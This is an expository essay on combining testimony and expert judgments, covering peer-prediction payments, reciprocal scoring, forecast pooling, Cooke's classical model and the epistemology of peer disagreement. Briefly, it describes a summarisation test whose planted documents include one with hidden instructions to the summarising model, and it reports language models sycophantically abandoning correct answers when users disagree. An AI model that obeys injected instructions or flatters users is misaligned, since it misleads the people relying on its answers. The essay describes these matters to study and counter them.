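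One kind of collusion remains, which is the reversal problem again. If everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, the reports contain the same information with the labels swapped. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, without prior knowledge of people's beliefs, no method that makes honesty an equilibrium can pay honest groups more than groups that swap labels. In practice, people are unlikely to coordinate on swapping labels, for example by calling every good meal "bad".

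In the peer truth serum, Faltings and colleagues' own method, people give only an answer. Each person is paid for matching a randomly chosen peer, and paid more if the matching answer has been rare so far. If 90% of earlier reports are "good" and 10% are "bad", a match on "bad" pays nine times as much as a match on "good". The method works if seeing something raises a person's estimate of how often others see it by a larger factor than it raises their estimate for any other answer.

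Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found "sparse and weak" evidence that they make people more truthful. He does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that respondents can't tell how their answers affect their pay, and an incentive that people don't understand is unlikely to change what they do.

### Forecasts that nobody will check

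Some forecasts can never be checked, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. Others can be checked only when it is too late for a reward to motivate the forecaster. For example, a forecaster has little reason to care about a payment due after a global catastrophe.

Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions in 2021. The organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups that cannot communicate with each other, takes each group's median forecast, and rewards a group for how close its median is to another group's. If each group expects the other to be honest and well informed, its best strategy is to work out the truth, because it expects the other group's median to be close to it.

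Lehmann reports that Karger and colleagues tested this with 1,284 online participants on ten forecasting tasks. Some participants had no incentive to be accurate, some were paid for accuracy against the real outcomes, and some were paid for matching a team of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Those paid to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. The method might work less well in a real application, because these participants had a proven team to predict. Two ordinary groups predicting each other might have less reason to think that the other would find the truth.

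Karger and his co-authors also used reciprocal scoring to estimate how different policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. In a 2025 study of forecasts of unlikely events, also in Lehmann's review, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues scored people against a combination of other people's forecasts. This improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against what happened.

The method's weakness is that it can reward people for withholding private information. Suppose one group finds evidence that a risk is 2%, but expects the other group, which lacks that evidence, to say 10%. The first group will earn more by reporting 10%.

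Self-resolving prediction markets are meant to reduce this problem. People forecast in sequence, and each person sees the earlier forecasts and can update them. The market closes at a random point, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moves the probability from 10% to 2% profits if later traders find the evidence convincing enough to stay near 2%. The design therefore relies on later traders knowing more than earlier ones, and traders earn little for evidence they cannot pass on.

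### Scoring sources before summarising them

An AI system that summarises web pages can't pay their authors, but it can decide whose pages to use. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, built a system on this principle. It works in four steps:

1. Draft a summary from some of the documents and split it into separate claims.
2. Have a language model record whether each of the remaining documents supports, contradicts or does not address each claim.
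3. Score each document by how often it agrees with others on the same claim, minus how often it agrees with them across different claims.
4. Drop the documents with low scores and write the summary from the rest.

The claims used to judge a document always come from other documents, so authors cannot choose the claims that decide their score. Step 3 is a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. It doesn't require anyone to predict what others will say, because a typical set of documents contains many claims to compare.

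The researchers tested the system on two sets of questions, Natural Questions and ClashEval. For each question, they used a language model to write seven documents: four faithful paraphrases of the reference answer, one correct but very short document, one with plausible false information, and one with hidden instructions to the summarising model.

| Share of summaries with the right answer | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
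|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Model told to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Claims filtered by majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Documents filtered by score | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These are large gains, but the test documents suited the method. Four of the seven restated the same correct text, so agreement was a better guide to truth than it often is on the web. Jiang and colleagues also added four documents that contradicted every claim. A majority-based score rewarded these documents, while the researchers' own method scored them near zero.

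A bloc of documents that contradicts every claim is easy to detect because its position never varies. But if two documents follow a shared script that supports half of the claims and contradicts the other half, they agree with each other on every claim but on only half of the comparisons across claims. The pair scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the 0.18 that two honest sources score if each is right 80% of the time. Jiang and his co-authors rule this out by assuming that documents err independently, so the system still needs to correct for copying first. The method also cost about seven cents per question at commercial prices, which may be too much for routine searches.

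### A truth serum as a training reward

Language models often change a correct answer when a user disagrees, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the truth serum to train a model not to do this, without giving it any correct answers. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 responses to a prompt that included a user's opinion. Each response gave an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The researchers scored the 64 responses as if they came from 64 people, and trained the model to favour the high-scoring ones.

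The main test used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and 100 questions it had not seen in training. Training with the truth serum reduced the share of questions on which the model changed its answer when the user stated an opinion from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under this pressure from 80% to 93%. A version that rewarded correct answers cut the rate of changed answers to 5%, so on this measure the truth serum did about as well without an answer key. Training on ready-made examples with correct answers cut the rate to 1%, using about one eightieth of the computation.

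The result may not generalise. In the same test, three of four other models hardly changed. The fourth, Phi-3, improved, but longer training made it give the same answers whatever the user said. The researchers used the correct answers to choose a version from earlier in training. They also trained each set-up only once.

The theory also doesn't explain the result well. Rewarding the predictions alone worked almost as well as using the full score, although that reward doesn't depend on the answer. The peer truth serum, which has weaker guarantees, also worked, while a version of the truth serum with stronger guarantees for small groups did not. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving larger rewards for rarer answers is what matters, but they call this a conjecture.

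When one model acts as the whole group, its responses automatically share a prior, which is hard to ensure with people. But they also share the model's misconceptions, so the reward can at best teach the model to report what it already believes.

### Documents without predictions

The main obstacle to using surprisingly popular answers on existing testimony is that witnesses rarely recorded what they expected others to say. Captain Parker swore to what happened at Lexington but did not estimate how many other witnesses would agree with him, and nobody can ask him now.

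Some documents contain a rough substitute for a numerical prediction of what others will say. An author who writes "contrary to popular belief, the capital is Harrisburg" has answered the question and predicted that most people will get it wrong. This deserves some weight, since it suggests that the author knows the popular answer and has a reason to reject it. But conspiracy theorists also say that most people are wrong, and the phrase gives no percentage to compare with the actual share of people who give the popular answer.

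An AI system could also estimate the predictions itself, for instance by asking a language model what share of people would say yes. It could then identify which answers are more common than the model predicted. However, the argument for the method depends on predictions from the people who hold the evidence. In the Reno example, those who knew the answer predicted a different split from those who did not, and a single estimate from a model would not capture that difference.

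The method is therefore most practical where a system collects the testimony itself, as in a survey, an expert panel or a labelling project. Adding the second question takes little extra work. According to Prelec and colleagues, people who find it too hard tend to predict an even split or guess at random, which only moves the result closer to an ordinary majority vote.

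## Combining experts' probabilities

Experts often state a probability instead of answering yes or no. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist who must advise Florida's governor on whether to evacuate Miami. Three models put the chance that a hurricane will hit the city at 10%, 25% and 70%. Counting these as votes would give two to one against a hit and hide a substantial risk. Pooling, which means combining the probabilities themselves, keeps more of the information.

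### Two kinds of average

Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of the probabilities, which is 35% for the hurricane. Logarithmic pooling converts each probability to log-odds, averages those and converts the result back, which gives 31%. Either method can give some experts more influence through weights w that add up to one:

linear pool: p = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

logarithmic pool: log-odds of p = Σ wᵢ × (log-odds of pᵢ)

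Linear and logarithmic pooling differ most when one expert is almost certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates that if one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool is about 3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this in favour of logarithmic pooling, because an expert who gives an outcome a low probability has a strong effect on the result. But this also lets one overconfident expert dominate. If any expert with a positive weight says 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0%, unless another says 100%, in which case the pool is undefined.

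Linear and logarithmic pooling also each have a useful property that the other lacks. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether a system pools the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give a claim probabilities of 60% and 90%, and then both accept new evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Their probabilities fall to 14% and 50%, which linear pooling averages to 32%. If the system instead pools the original probabilities to get 75% and then applies the evidence, it gets 25%. Logarithmic pooling gives 29% in either order. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, within a broad class of rules, only logarithmic pools have it.

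Linear pooling has the advantage when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose two historians give these probabilities for who fired first at Lexington:

| | A British regular | Someone behind a wall | Someone in a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian A | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Historian B | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Logarithmic pool | 47% | 26% | 26% |

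Both historians put the chance that a regular fired first at 40%, but logarithmic pooling gives 47%. If the system had merged the last two answers into "someone on the provincial side" before pooling, it would have got 40%. The result of logarithmic pooling therefore depends on how finely the system divides the question. Linear pooling gives the same probability whether the system merges the answers before or after pooling, a property that *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls the marginalisation property.

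According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan and his co-authors point out that no formula can have both properties unless it simply copies one expert. The paper also cites critics who doubt that this matters, because a pooled probability is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. For a single yes-or-no claim, marginalisation is not a concern, and the main problem is that both averages can be too cautious.

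### When the answer should be more extreme than the average

The experts at 60% and 90% show why. Their odds are 1.5 and 9.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 | 75% |
| Logarithmic pool | odds of √(1.5 × 9) = 3.7 | 79% |
| Bayes' rule, with independent evidence and an even prior | odds of 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 | 93% |

If the prior was 50%, the expert at 60% has seen weak evidence for the claim. If the expert at 90% has not seen that evidence, learning about it should make them more confident. Both averages instead give a probability below 90%.

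Extremising corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability away from one half, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. The right multiplier depends on how much evidence the experts share. If two calibrated experts have independent evidence, it is 2, which gives 93%. If they have seen the same evidence and differ only because of random errors of judgment, it is about 1, which leaves the logarithmic pool at 79%. For cases between these two, the effective number of sources is a reasonable guide to the multiplier. If the correlation between the experts' errors is 0.5, that number is 1.33, which gives 85%.

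Pushing away from one half is correct only if the experts started there. Suppose both knew that 90% of such claims are true. The expert who says 90% has then learned nothing new, while the one who says 60% has found evidence against the claim. If their evidence is independent, the right answer is 60%, and extremising would move the result in the wrong direction. The general rule for independent evidence is

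log-odds of the claim = prior log-odds + Σ (expert's log-odds − prior log-odds).

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that even an optimally weighted average is underconfident, especially when forecasters use very different information. It also points out that the amount and direction of extremising depend on past questions with known outcomes. A system without such questions has to assume how much the experts' evidence overlaps.

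Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports the link between shared information and extremising. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament organised by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 forecasters by their results. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast from a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising. These forecasters know a lot and work in groups, so each one's forecast already reflects most of what the team knows. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise more highly also needed less extremising.

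An AI system that pools forecasts from a close-knit team should therefore extremise less than one that pools forecasts from strangers with different sources. However, the tournament result does not show which multiplier to use for a new question. The organisers could find the right amount only because they eventually learned whether the events had happened.

### An experiment with 1,200 claims

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for pooling people's probability judgments. In the study, 376 people online rated the probability of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, with 20 seconds for each. The table shows roughly how often each rule's answer was on the right side of 50% when it had many ratings per claim.

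| Rule | Accuracy | Gain over majority vote | Known answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 62% | −8 points | None |
| Majority vote | 70% | – | None |
| Linear pool | 75% | 5 points | None |
| Logarithmic pool | 77% | 7 points | None |
| Logarithmic pool, corrected for each person's calibration | 82% | 12 points | 600 |
| Model of how each person rates claims | 83% | 13 points | None |

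The averages beat the majority vote because people who were more confident were also more often right. This does not hold for every question. On the Philadelphia question, people who answered incorrectly were as confident as those who answered correctly.

The calibration method used 600 claims with known answers to learn how far each person exaggerated their evidence and whether they leaned towards true or false. If someone's log-odds are typically twice as large as they should be, their "90%" counts as 75%. Correcting everyone by the same amount didn't help, so the benefit came from correcting for differences between people.

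The last method in the table extends the Dawid-Skene model from yes-or-no reports to probabilities. It divides the scale from 0% to 100% into five bands and estimates how often each person uses each band for true claims and for false ones. It used no known answers and was about as accurate as the calibration method, but it needs many ratings from each person.

None of these methods could set the right level of confidence without known answers. Adding up the experts' log-odds, which is right for independent evidence, made the results far too confident. Averaging them made the results too cautious, which suggests that the experts' evidence partly overlapped. The model in the last row was also overconfident, because it assumes independence. Stinson and colleagues corrected the pooled probabilities using at most 100 claims with known answers, and the correction also worked on new claims.

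The experiment also favoured the methods in some ways. Half of the claims were true, so an even prior was correct, and participants had no reason to mislead anyone. The researchers varied the feedback and the imaginary rewards and found no significant effect on the pooled results. But they say their methods do not deal with someone who builds a good record and then lies about a particular claim.

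### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed a different approach, now known as the classical model, which tests experts before combining their judgments. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, along with the target questions, which nobody can check. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes one study in which, for a test question, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella (the answer was 200).

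The model usually deals with quantities. For each one, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think that there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should therefore fall below an expert's low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the model measures departures from these shares:

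T = 2N × Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the actual share of true values in each of the four ranges and pₖ is the expected share. The calibration score is the p-value of T, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With ten test questions, three experts might score as follows:

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration score |
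|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

Expert C was 90% sure that each true value lay between the low and high values, but six of the ten fell outside. Results like this are common. According to Cooke and colleagues, about three quarters of 530 experts in studies since 2006 failed a calibration test at the usual 5% level.

Scoring calibration alone would favour experts who give very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × informativeness. If A, B and C have informativeness scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, their weights are 47%, 53% and less than 1%. B overtakes the better-calibrated A by giving narrower ranges, while C gives the narrowest ranges but is too poorly calibrated to gain much weight. In practice, the model also gives zero weight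 to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, which it sets to maximise the combined score. It then takes a linear pool of the experts' full probability distributions.

### Do the weights beat equal ones?

Experts can be weighted by their performance on test questions or given equal weights. To compare the two methods, researchers set the performance weights using some of the test questions and score both methods on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the data to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

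These results use the model's own combined score, and the advantage of performance weights comes entirely from informativeness. In the larger comparison, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. But performance weights roughly doubled informativeness, which corresponds to halving the width of a 90% range, so the combined score rose by a factor of about 1.6. The loss in calibration may be harmless, because both scores are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average. However, with ten test questions, only two are left for scoring, which is too few to detect much overconfidence. A system that mainly needs to avoid overconfidence therefore has less reason to prefer performance weights than these results suggest.

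Performance weights help most when a panel includes at least one very good expert. They raised the combined score by a factor of 2.1 in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but by a factor of only 1.2 in the others.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to performance weights. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

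Cooke argues that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. Weights based on how well each expert predicted the tosses are then equal, and the pool gives heads 50%. But if the researcher removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool gives tails only 32%. The researcher then tests this prediction on the tail that was removed. Removing a head likewise lowers the pool's probability of heads to 32%, so performance weights do badly on every toss.

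The objection is sound, but the example also shows how much one test question can change the weights. Colson and Cooke found that in real studies, removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Clemen also proposed judging the model by how close its middle estimate comes to the truth. On that measure, performance weights did better in 74% of the predictions in a study by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues.

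Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives experts their best expected score when they state what they really believe. Colson and Cooke reply that the combined score has this property in the long run, which is less reassuring with only ten questions. Cooke developed the model and co-wrote both favourable comparisons, though the data are public and other researchers have found similar results.

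### From test questions to the question nobody can check

Because the target question has no answer key, the classical model relies on the assumption that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the target. Cooke and colleagues tested part of this assumption by randomly shuffling the answers to each test question among a panel's members, which created artificial experts with no consistent skill. If the original differences between experts were only luck, a panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others across the test questions, although the researchers estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

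Weights based on test questions must still apply to the target question, and the case for that is stronger the more closely the questions match. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends test questions about events that have not yet happened over questions about the past, and distinguishes questions in the experts' own field from less closely related ones. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the researchers tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about changes after Brexit. The subject was the same, but an expert who understood how prices had responded to ordinary shocks might not have understood how they would respond to leaving the European Union.

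Very similar test questions create another problem, because their answers may all depend on the same event. If ten questions concern food prices in one year and the price of oil unexpectedly doubles, even a well-calibrated expert may miss on most of them. The calibration score counts each miss as a separate failure. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

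More varied questions would reduce this problem, but they would also be less like the target. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes the method as "fairly demanding". An AI system can use it only where it can put test questions to the experts or find their past answers to similar ones. When the system has only documents, it has to judge their authors by their credentials and track records, which the next section discusses.

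### What the spread of opinion can hide

The spread of experts' answers is not a reliable measure of uncertainty. If ten experts all give a claim 50%, they agree completely, but the claim is as uncertain as it can be. Experts can also disagree when their combined evidence supports a confident answer, as with the independent experts whose estimates of 60% and 90% combine to 93%.

For quantities, a simple formula separates the two. If a system takes a linear pool of the experts' distributions,

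total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates.

The first term measures how unsure the experts are, and the second measures how much they disagree. The second term is far larger in an example from Cooke and colleagues, where one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. If both experts' distributions are bell-shaped, the variances of those distributions average about 0.1, while the variance of the experts' central estimates is 25.

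Averaging the ends of their ranges gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider almost impossible. That range is as narrow as either original, so it hides their disagreement. A linear pool of the distributions keeps both possibilities, but a system can still lose them when it summarises the result. If it reports only an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 5, a reader who assumes a bell curve will put about half of the probability between 2 and 9, where neither expert puts any.

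A pooled probability for a yes-or-no claim can hide two camps even more easily. If one expert says 1% and another says 99%, both kinds of pool give 50%, the same as for two experts who each say 50%. The first two may have different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently, and finding out why they disagree could nearly settle the question, while the two who say 50% may have nothing more to offer. A system should therefore keep the individual probabilities, even if it needs a single figure to make a decision.

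The way a claim's ratings are distributed can also help predict whether the claim is true. Stinson and colleagues trained a simple model on each claim's average rating and on how spread out and lopsided its ratings were. With 188 ratings per claim, the model was about 83% accurate on new claims rated by new people, without using any information about individuals' records. But it needed at least 100 claims with known answers for training, and it had no significant advantage over simpler methods when there were 25 or fewer ratings per claim.

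## Judging experts from outside their field

An AI system that has only documents can't ask their authors test questions, and it may also be unable to follow the technical argument between them. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a novice can decide whom to believe by assessing the issue directly or by assessing the reliability of the people testifying. The paper calls the first approach "extremely unpromising" because training gives the experts such an advantage. Alvin Goldman therefore concentrates on assessing the people. In *Experts*, he lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

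### Five kinds of evidence in one dispute

Suppose two health economists disagree about whether a new cancer drug is worth its price. Economist A says it is, in a study funded by the manufacturer, and Economist B says it isn't, in a study funded by a charity. They disagree mainly about how long patients will live after the trial ends, and the system can't tell whose statistical model is better.

The system can still check parts of the arguments. Only an expert can judge A's choice of survival curve, but anyone can look up how long the trial followed its patients. Goldman adds that a novice can learn from how a debate goes. If B rebuts each of A's points and A never answers B's, this is some sign that B knows more. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can produce them. In written debates, a missing reply may just mean that A never saw the criticism.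 Rebuttals also take little effort now that a language model can write a plausible one to almost anything. A technical style can also mislead models, as a later section describes.

Suppose 12 other economists side with A and five with B. Economists who would agree with A whether or not A was right add no evidence, so the system needs to know how the 12 formed their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who doesn't know how experts formed their opinions may presume they did so independently. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. All 12 might be using a survival model that A published. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they analysed different patients, or if they looked for flaws in A's reasoning before accepting it.

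Credentials are a less obvious form of agreement. Goldman points out that people award them to candidates who, in their judgment, have mastered the methods and accept the facts they consider fundamental. If the whole field's survival models are too optimistic, its best-qualified members will be those who learned them most thoroughly. Goldman cites a 1994 critique by Robyn Dawes, who doubted the expertise of mental health professionals despite the importance their profession attached to credentials. Credentials must also match the point in dispute. A degree in oncology would help B predict survival but not judge what a year of life is worth.

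On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and those with drug-company sponsors only 5%. A rough calculation shows how weak A's evidence may be. If both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were always right, 38 of every 100 drugs are poor value. Even if the company studies were never wrong about a good drug, they reached unfavourable conclusions about only five of those 38. Of the 95 drugs that received no unfavourable conclusion, 62 are good value. A's favourable verdict therefore raises the probability that the drug is worth its price from 62% to only 65%, while an unfavourable verdict from a company-funded study would have been strong evidence against it.

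Part of the real gap may be innocent, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. B's charity may also have an interest, for example if it campaigns for lower prices. A bias that affects a whole discipline is harder for a novice to detect. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. Other experts in the field and the people who award its credentials will then share the bias.

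Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's predictions without knowing the field, because some claims that only experts can judge today will later be easy for anyone to check. Few people can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A correct answer is better evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers. Guessing the right medicine out of 1,000 is about as unlikely as guessing ten yes-or-no questions correctly in a row.

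Nobody will ever observe whether the drug is worth its price, because that depends partly on how much people value an extra year of life. But A and B may have made earlier survival forecasts that the system can check. If A overestimated survival in nine out of ten cases and B in five, A's errors tend to favor the drug. As with Cooke's test questions, this helps only if performance on the checkable questions carries over to the disputed one. Goldman notes that a juror can't look up the records of rival witnesses. An AI system with a search tool often can, so this evidence may be more useful to it than to most novices.

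In this invented example, the system should lean towards B because of the funding and the forecasts. It should give little weight to the majority for A until it knows how those 12 economists reached their view.

### When equally good judges disagree

Goldman's novice has no usable opinion about the disputed question, but an AI system often has one. It then has to decide how much weight to give its own opinion relative to the sources' opinions. Philosophers have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which two people with the same evidence and equal ability, called epistemic peers, reach different conclusions.

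Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes five friends who split a restaurant bill. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have been equally accurate in the past, and neither is unusually tired or unsure tonight. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives nearly the same result. Once they disagree, each has a 49% chance of being right, with about a 3% chance that both are wrong.

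This is an example of the equal-weight view. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that after a disagreement, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given before thinking the question through, taking into account what you have since learned about the circumstances. If you expected to be right in half of such disagreements, you should now be 50% confident. If you knew that your friend couldn't think straight in hot weather and the day turned out hot, you could be more confident.

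Elga argues that any other rule would let people rate themselves above others without evidence. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right in about 70 of them and were clearly the better judge, without having learned the result of any race.

Christensen also considers the reply that both opinions might be reasonable, so each person can keep their own. He imagines two doctors who assign probabilities of 65% and 35% to the diagnosis that calls for an extremely painful treatment. The first doctor can hardly keep recommending the treatment based on the 65% estimate while admitting that the colleague's 35% is just as well supported.

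### A source should not lose credit just for disagreeing

The equal-weight view depends on a requirement of independence. When deciding who has probably made a mistake, you must set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. Without this requirement, either diner could say, "My answer is right, so my friend has made a mistake."

We can doubt someone for reasons that are independent of the question in dispute. Parents tend to overrate their children, so a friend's belief that her child is the best violinist in the school should count for less, whoever the best violinist is. Christensen gives a harder case, in which a friend says that each share of the bill is $450, more than the whole table owes. It seems right to dismiss this answer, but the obvious reason for dismissing it is also the reason for thinking it false. Christensen answers that checking a share against the total is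 much more reliable than mental arithmetic, whoever does it, and that the friend has probably not made the check.

Being very confident is not enough by itself. In another of Christensen's examples, a friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. To find the ticket's number, you have to add up three figures printed on it. You add them and find that she has lost, but she adds them and announces that she has won. Suppose each of you makes a mistake once in 100 sums, and a wrong sum has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the winning number. Two explanations remain:

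- She won and you made a mistake: 1/1,000,000 × 99/100 × 1/100.
- She lost and made a mistake that happened to produce the winning number: 99/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000,000, treating the chance that she lost as 1.

The explanations are equally likely, so your confidence that she lost should fall from 99.9999% to about 50%.

An AI system breaks the independence requirement if it rates a document as unreliable for contradicting its answer and then uses that rating to defend the answer, because this counts its own opinion twice. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement can have a similar problem, since they lower a source's rating when it differs from the current best estimate. One remedy is to rate each source only on its other claims before weighing its report on the disputed one.

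### Does the original evidence still count?

The main objection to the equal-weight view is that it ignores the evidence the two people started with. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly imagines two peers who give a hypothesis probabilities of 20% and 80%. Their shared evidence supports 20%. On the equal-weight view as Kelly understands it, both should move to 50%, and they should do the same if the evidence had supported 80%. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but the peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that 80% is now reasonable, since neither has given the other any good reason to believe the hypothesis.

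Kelly proposes the total evidence view, on which people should weigh the original evidence together with how their peers interpreted it. Peers' opinions matter because even someone who has reasoned perfectly can't be sure of having done so. Kelly gives the example of a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues, who independently reject it. She should become less confident, although she is right. If she starts out 99% sure that the proof is sound, and each colleague judges proofs correctly 95% of the time, one rejection should lower her confidence to 84%, two to 22% and three to 1%. Kelly accepts that the opinions of enough independent peers will outweigh almost any original evidence. In the $450 case, he thinks the original evidence easily outweighs the friend's opinion.

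Elga replies to views of this kind that being right does not tell you that you are right. Even if you have judged the horse races much better than your friend, comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence of it. The person who misread the evidence may feel just as sure and will apply Kelly's advice to the wrong conclusion. Kelly answers that peers can do more than compare conclusions. When two thermometers disagree, their owners see only the readings, but people who explain their reasons can find the errors in each other's arguments.

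This reply has limited force for a system working outside its field. If the system can't tell a good survival model from a bad one, looking at the mechanism doesn't help, and Kelly's view gives it little reason to favour its own opinion. If the dispute depends on a calculation the system can redo, Kelly's view lets that calculation count directly. The equal-weight view can reach a similar result by treating the calculation as an unusually reliable method.

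Another common worry is that the equal-weight view would make people suspend judgment on almost every controversial question. Elga denies that it would, while Kelly thinks that many people are too confident about such questions anyway. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that philosophers disagree about the equal-weight view itself. In an interview with 3:16am, Christensen admitted that he was less confident in the general approach than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, but suspected that he was still a bit more confident than the approach allowed.

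### The standing of the system's own judgment

We can apply Elga's definition of a peer to an AI system without deciding whether the system has beliefs. Under that definition, you count someone as your peer on a claim if you think you would each be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. Kelly imagines a weather machine that enters a certain state before rain and is right 70% of the time, about as often as its builder and his fellow forecasters. The machine's state is then evidence of rain in much the same way as a colleague's forecast.

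When the system disagrees with a source about a yes-or-no claim, it can combine the two answers with Bayes' rule, just as it would for two conflicting sources. The table shows this for three questions about the drug study, using invented reliabilities and assuming independent errors and even prior odds.

| Question | System | Source | Chance that the system is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
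| Is the arithmetic correct? | 0.99 | 0.95 | 84% |
| Does the summary match the trial report? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Is the survival model suitable? | 0.60 | 0.90 | 14% |

The same system can therefore be a better judge than its sources on one question in a document, their equal on another and a novice on a third. It has to estimate its reliability from its record on similar questions with known answers. If it instead assumes that it was right in most past disagreements, it makes the same mistake as the self-promoting racing judge.

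The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for a system that learned from the same experts' writing. Kelly discusses a human parallel from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. To the extent that the students were just following their teachers, their opinions add nothing to their teachers' opinions, like those of the guru's followers.

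A system that has absorbed a field's literature is in a similar position to those students. If the 12 economists' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.85 independent sources. Adding the system's opinion as a thirteenth, with the same correlation, raises this to only 1.86. The system's agreement with the literature should therefore hardly increase anyone's confidence.

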